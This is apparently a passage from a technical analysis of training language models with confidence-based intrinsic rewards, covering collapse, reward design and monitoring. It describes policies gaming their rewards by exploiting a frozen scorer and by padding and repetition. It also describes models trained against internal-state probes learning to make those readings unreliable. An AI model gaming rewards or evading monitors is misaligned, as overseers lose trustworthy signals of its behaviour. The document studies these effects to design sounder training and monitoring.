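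In one test, the model was trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on two other benchmarks still rose. The gain can't have come from reinforcing right answers to the training problems. The model more likely learned general habits, such as finishing a solution and putting the answer in the expected place, which would also fit the early gains in the other studies. He et al. also found that training on problems where the model's favourite answer was wrong could lead it to correct its answers to two unseen problems. These were the same two problems it had learned to answer correctly when trained on them alone, so they were unusually favourable tests.

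The starting model matters too. Under majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a supervised version lasted longer. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by about step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed stable throughout. This agrees with the tests on frozen models, where falling answer entropy usually accompanied a better chance of success in tuned models but often a worse one in Llama base models.

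### Confidence rewards for programming

Majority voting is hard to apply to programs, because two correct programs can look quite different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested only rewards based on the policy's own probabilities. They rewarded self-certainty, low token entropy, a high average log-probability, and a large gap between the two most likely tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, normally with 16 responses per problem and no penalty.

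The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench in percent, with the peak first and the last measurement second.

| Reward | 16 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses with a penalty of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 / 9.3 | – / 14.6 | 15.0 / 13.0 |
| Low token entropy | 16.6 / 13.9 | 14.9 / 13.1 | 16.0 / 12.7 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1 / 13.9 | 15.6 / 14.1 | 15.3 / 14.2 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0 / 13.3 | 15.6 / 13.4 | 15.9 / 14.1 |

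Every cell with both numbers shows a decline. Neither using more responses nor adding the penalty prevented it, though two of the rewards ended slightly higher with the penalty. The penalty's apparently larger benefit for self-certainty is misleading, because the run with the penalty ended at step 80, while the run without it ended at step 200 and had far longer to decline. The self-certainty run with 8 responses also ended at step 80. GRPO with real test results ended at 15.4 percent with 16 responses and 15.6 percent with 8.

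Jin and colleagues report that under all four confidence rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with 5,300 under GRPO. All four rewards are averages over tokens, which encouraged repetition and padding in the maths experiments. Responses may have shortened here because this model reasons at length before it answers, and the reasoning contains most of its uncertain tokens. Cutting the reasoning raises the average confidence of the remaining tokens.

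The paper's appendix, however, describes runs with 16 responses in which three of the rewards drove the length up to about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. The listed settings are the same as in the main experiment, so either some setting differed or the direction of the collapse can vary between runs. Entropy fell to very low values in both the main experiment and the appendix runs.

The decline also made confidence less useful as a signal. At step 105, all four of Jin and colleagues' confidence measures separated right from wrong programs better in the policy trained by GRPO than in the policies trained on confidence, where confidence had risen for both. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500, where self-certainty separated right from wrong answers best after Intuitor. Both results can be correct, because Zhao and colleagues' training was much less damaging and used a different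 model and subject. The results suggest that a short period of training on confidence can strengthen the signal before a longer one weakens it.

A confidence reward might still be useful as a warm-up, though Jin and colleagues' programming runs suggest that the timing of the switch to real test results matters. They trained checkpoints from the self-certainty run for 40 more steps with test results as the reward. The checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1 percent, about the same as GRPO from the start, but those from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5 and 12.0 percent. With token entropy as the earlier reward, the step-105 checkpoint recovered to 14.8 percent, so the damage isn't always lasting. On maths, Zhao and colleagues got 67.2 percent on MATH500 from one pass of Intuitor followed by one of GRPO, compared with 64.4 percent from two passes of GRPO.

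### When the signal is only an input

All of these experiments rewarded confidence directly. When entropy is an input to an auxiliary model, it affects the policy update through that model's output, so the results apply only to the extent that this output can raise the policy's reward or advantage.

If the auxiliary model's output is used as a baseline that depends only on the prefix, and the whole return comes from an answer check, the baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient and the sharpening result doesn't apply. A policy that makes the critic's estimates less accurate gets noisier training but no reward for it.

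A critic that bootstraps is easier to exploit, because if it overvalues confident prefixes, it also rewards the policy for reaching them. But if the critic keeps training on checked answers, its training data will then include more of those prefixes, and it will learn their true chance of success. The exploitation lasts as long as the policy changes faster than training corrects the critic. A frozen critic is never corrected, as with the frozen scorer that Intuitor's policy exploited after about a hundred updates.

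The risk is greatest when the auxiliary model's score enters the reward. Suppose the reward is $R+c\,\hat s$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat s$ is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with confidence. By the formula for the optimum, training multiplies the odds between two responses by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta R + c\,\Delta\hat s}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ means the difference between them. Take the reader from the example of drift, which gives a score of 0.27 to a response with a mean entropy of 0.7 nats and 0.73 to one with 0.5 nats. With $c=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, training makes the more confident of two wrong responses 2.5 times as likely relative to the other. A right response gains on a wrong one by a factor of at least 2,981, even if the right one has the lowest possible score and the wrong one the highest. Keeping the verifiable reward therefore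 protects the choice between right and wrong answers, while the score can still distort the choice among responses with the same outcome. The score's upper limit also helps. Self-certainty can rise almost without end, but a policy that has pushed $\hat s$ close to 1 has little more to gain.

Group normalisation weakens this protection when every response in a group is wrong. Only the score then separates the responses, so the most confident one again gets a full-sized advantage. *ERR+* avoids this by giving its entropy bonus only to correct responses. A developer could also skip groups where all outcomes are the same.

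Even in a mixed group, a wrong response can get a positive advantage. Suppose one of eight responses is right and has a score of zero, one wrong response has the highest possible score, and the other six are wrong and have scores of zero. The high-scoring wrong response gets a reward above the group's average whenever the weight $c$ exceeds 1/7, so a weight of 0.2 would give it a positive advantage and a weight of 0.1 would not.

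Normalising the two signals separately removes even that limit. Zhao and colleagues tried this by averaging the advantages from self-certainty and from correct answers. In a group with two right responses out of eight, a wrong response has a GRPO advantage of −0.58. If its self-certainty advantage is +2, the average is +0.71, so the update reinforces it. In their experiment, rewarding correct answers was enough to prevent a collapse, but the mixture scored 81.7 percent on GSM8K and 63.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 83.6 and 63.6 percent for GRPO alone.

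In *Know When to Explore*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose DACE, a method that adds a small certainty term to the verifiable reward and sets its sign according to the problem's difficulty. If the policy fails more than 40 percent of its attempts at a problem, the term favours uncertain responses. Otherwise it favours confident ones. This fits the earlier two-answer example, in which growing confidence was a good sign on problems the policy usually solved and a bad sign on the others. With Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues report gains over GRPO of 2.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on AIME 2025. Each year's set has 30 problems, so the gains amount to about one problem in 2024 and less than half a problem in 2025.

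The paper's formula defines certainty as the negative of the average log-probability, which is high when the policy is uncertain. As printed, it would do the opposite of what the text describes on both easy and hard problems. The code presumably uses the intended sign. Even with that sign, if GRPO normalises the combined reward, the least confident response gets the largest advantage whenever every attempt fails. This keeps the policy from converging on a wrong answer, but it could also reward incoherent text.

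### Rewards that favour honest confidence

A plain bonus for confidence pays the policy to be confident whether or not it is right. A different kind of reward pays most when the confidence matches the true chance of success. Suppose a response comes with a confidence $q$, and its reward is $R-(R-q)^2$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R-(R-q)^2\big] = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

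For any $p$, the best choice is $q=p$, so the policy can't gain by exaggerating its confidence. Its reward is then $p^2$, which rises only if the policy solves more problems.

The separate reward for being right is necessary. With the squared error alone, a policy that has a chance $p$ of success and reports it honestly has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$. This is zero both for a policy that is always right and for one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence. If the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome replaces the squared error, the expected reward becomes $p$ minus the entropy of the success-or-failure outcome. A policy with less than a 27 percent chance of success would then increase its expected reward by becoming more reliably wrong.

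An auxiliary model could supply $q$ by turning the policy's entropy into an estimated chance of success. Suppose that, with the same reader, the policy lowers its entropy enough to raise $q$ from 0.27 to 0.73 without becoming more accurate. The reward then rises by 0.46 for a right response and falls by 0.46 for a wrong one. This leaves the expected reward unchanged if the policy is right half the time and lowers it if the policy is right less often.

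None of the experiments above used such a rule. The argument for it is algebraic, and the algebra describes the optimum, not how training gets there. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distorts the rule slightly, because each response's own reward affects the divisor. Subtracting only the mean avoids this. The rule also requires checking whether answers are correct, so it can't remove the need for correct answers, which Intuitor tries to do. Finally, training would reward the policy for adjusting its entropy until the auxiliary model's confidence estimate was right, so entropy would become partly a way of reporting confidence instead of an independent measurement of it.

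To give the policy an incentive to keep its own signals reliable, its reward has to include the auxiliary model's prediction error. Training the auxiliary model with squared error, the usual loss for critics, makes accurate predictions optimal on the responses it has seen, but doesn't provide that incentive.

### Signals kept for monitoring

A developer can also leave a signal out of the reward, the advantage and the token weights, and use it only to monitor training for problems. Training then puts no direct pressure on the policy to change the signal, though the signal will still drift as the policy changes.

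Monitoring a signal works poorly if the policy trains on a closely related one. In the programming experiments, training on any of the four confidence rewards raised self-certainty from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2 by step 100, while GRPO left it at 24.5. A developer who rewarded low token entropy and monitored self-certainty would have seen both improve as the policy got worse. Response length and repetition were better warnings. The repetition measure rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030 under the confidence rewards, compared with 0.002 under GRPO. Accuracy on held-out problems with known answers is better still, because the policy can't raise it by becoming more confident.

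Probes of internal states need the same care, because researchers have found that models trained against them can learn to make the readings less reliable. Keeping a probe out of the reward reduces that pressure but doesn't always remove it. If a developer trains 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best reading, that reading will still tend to be too favourable. The pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of gradient updates, and the developer can estimate the size of the bias by testing the chosen policy on problems with checked answers that weren't used to choose it.
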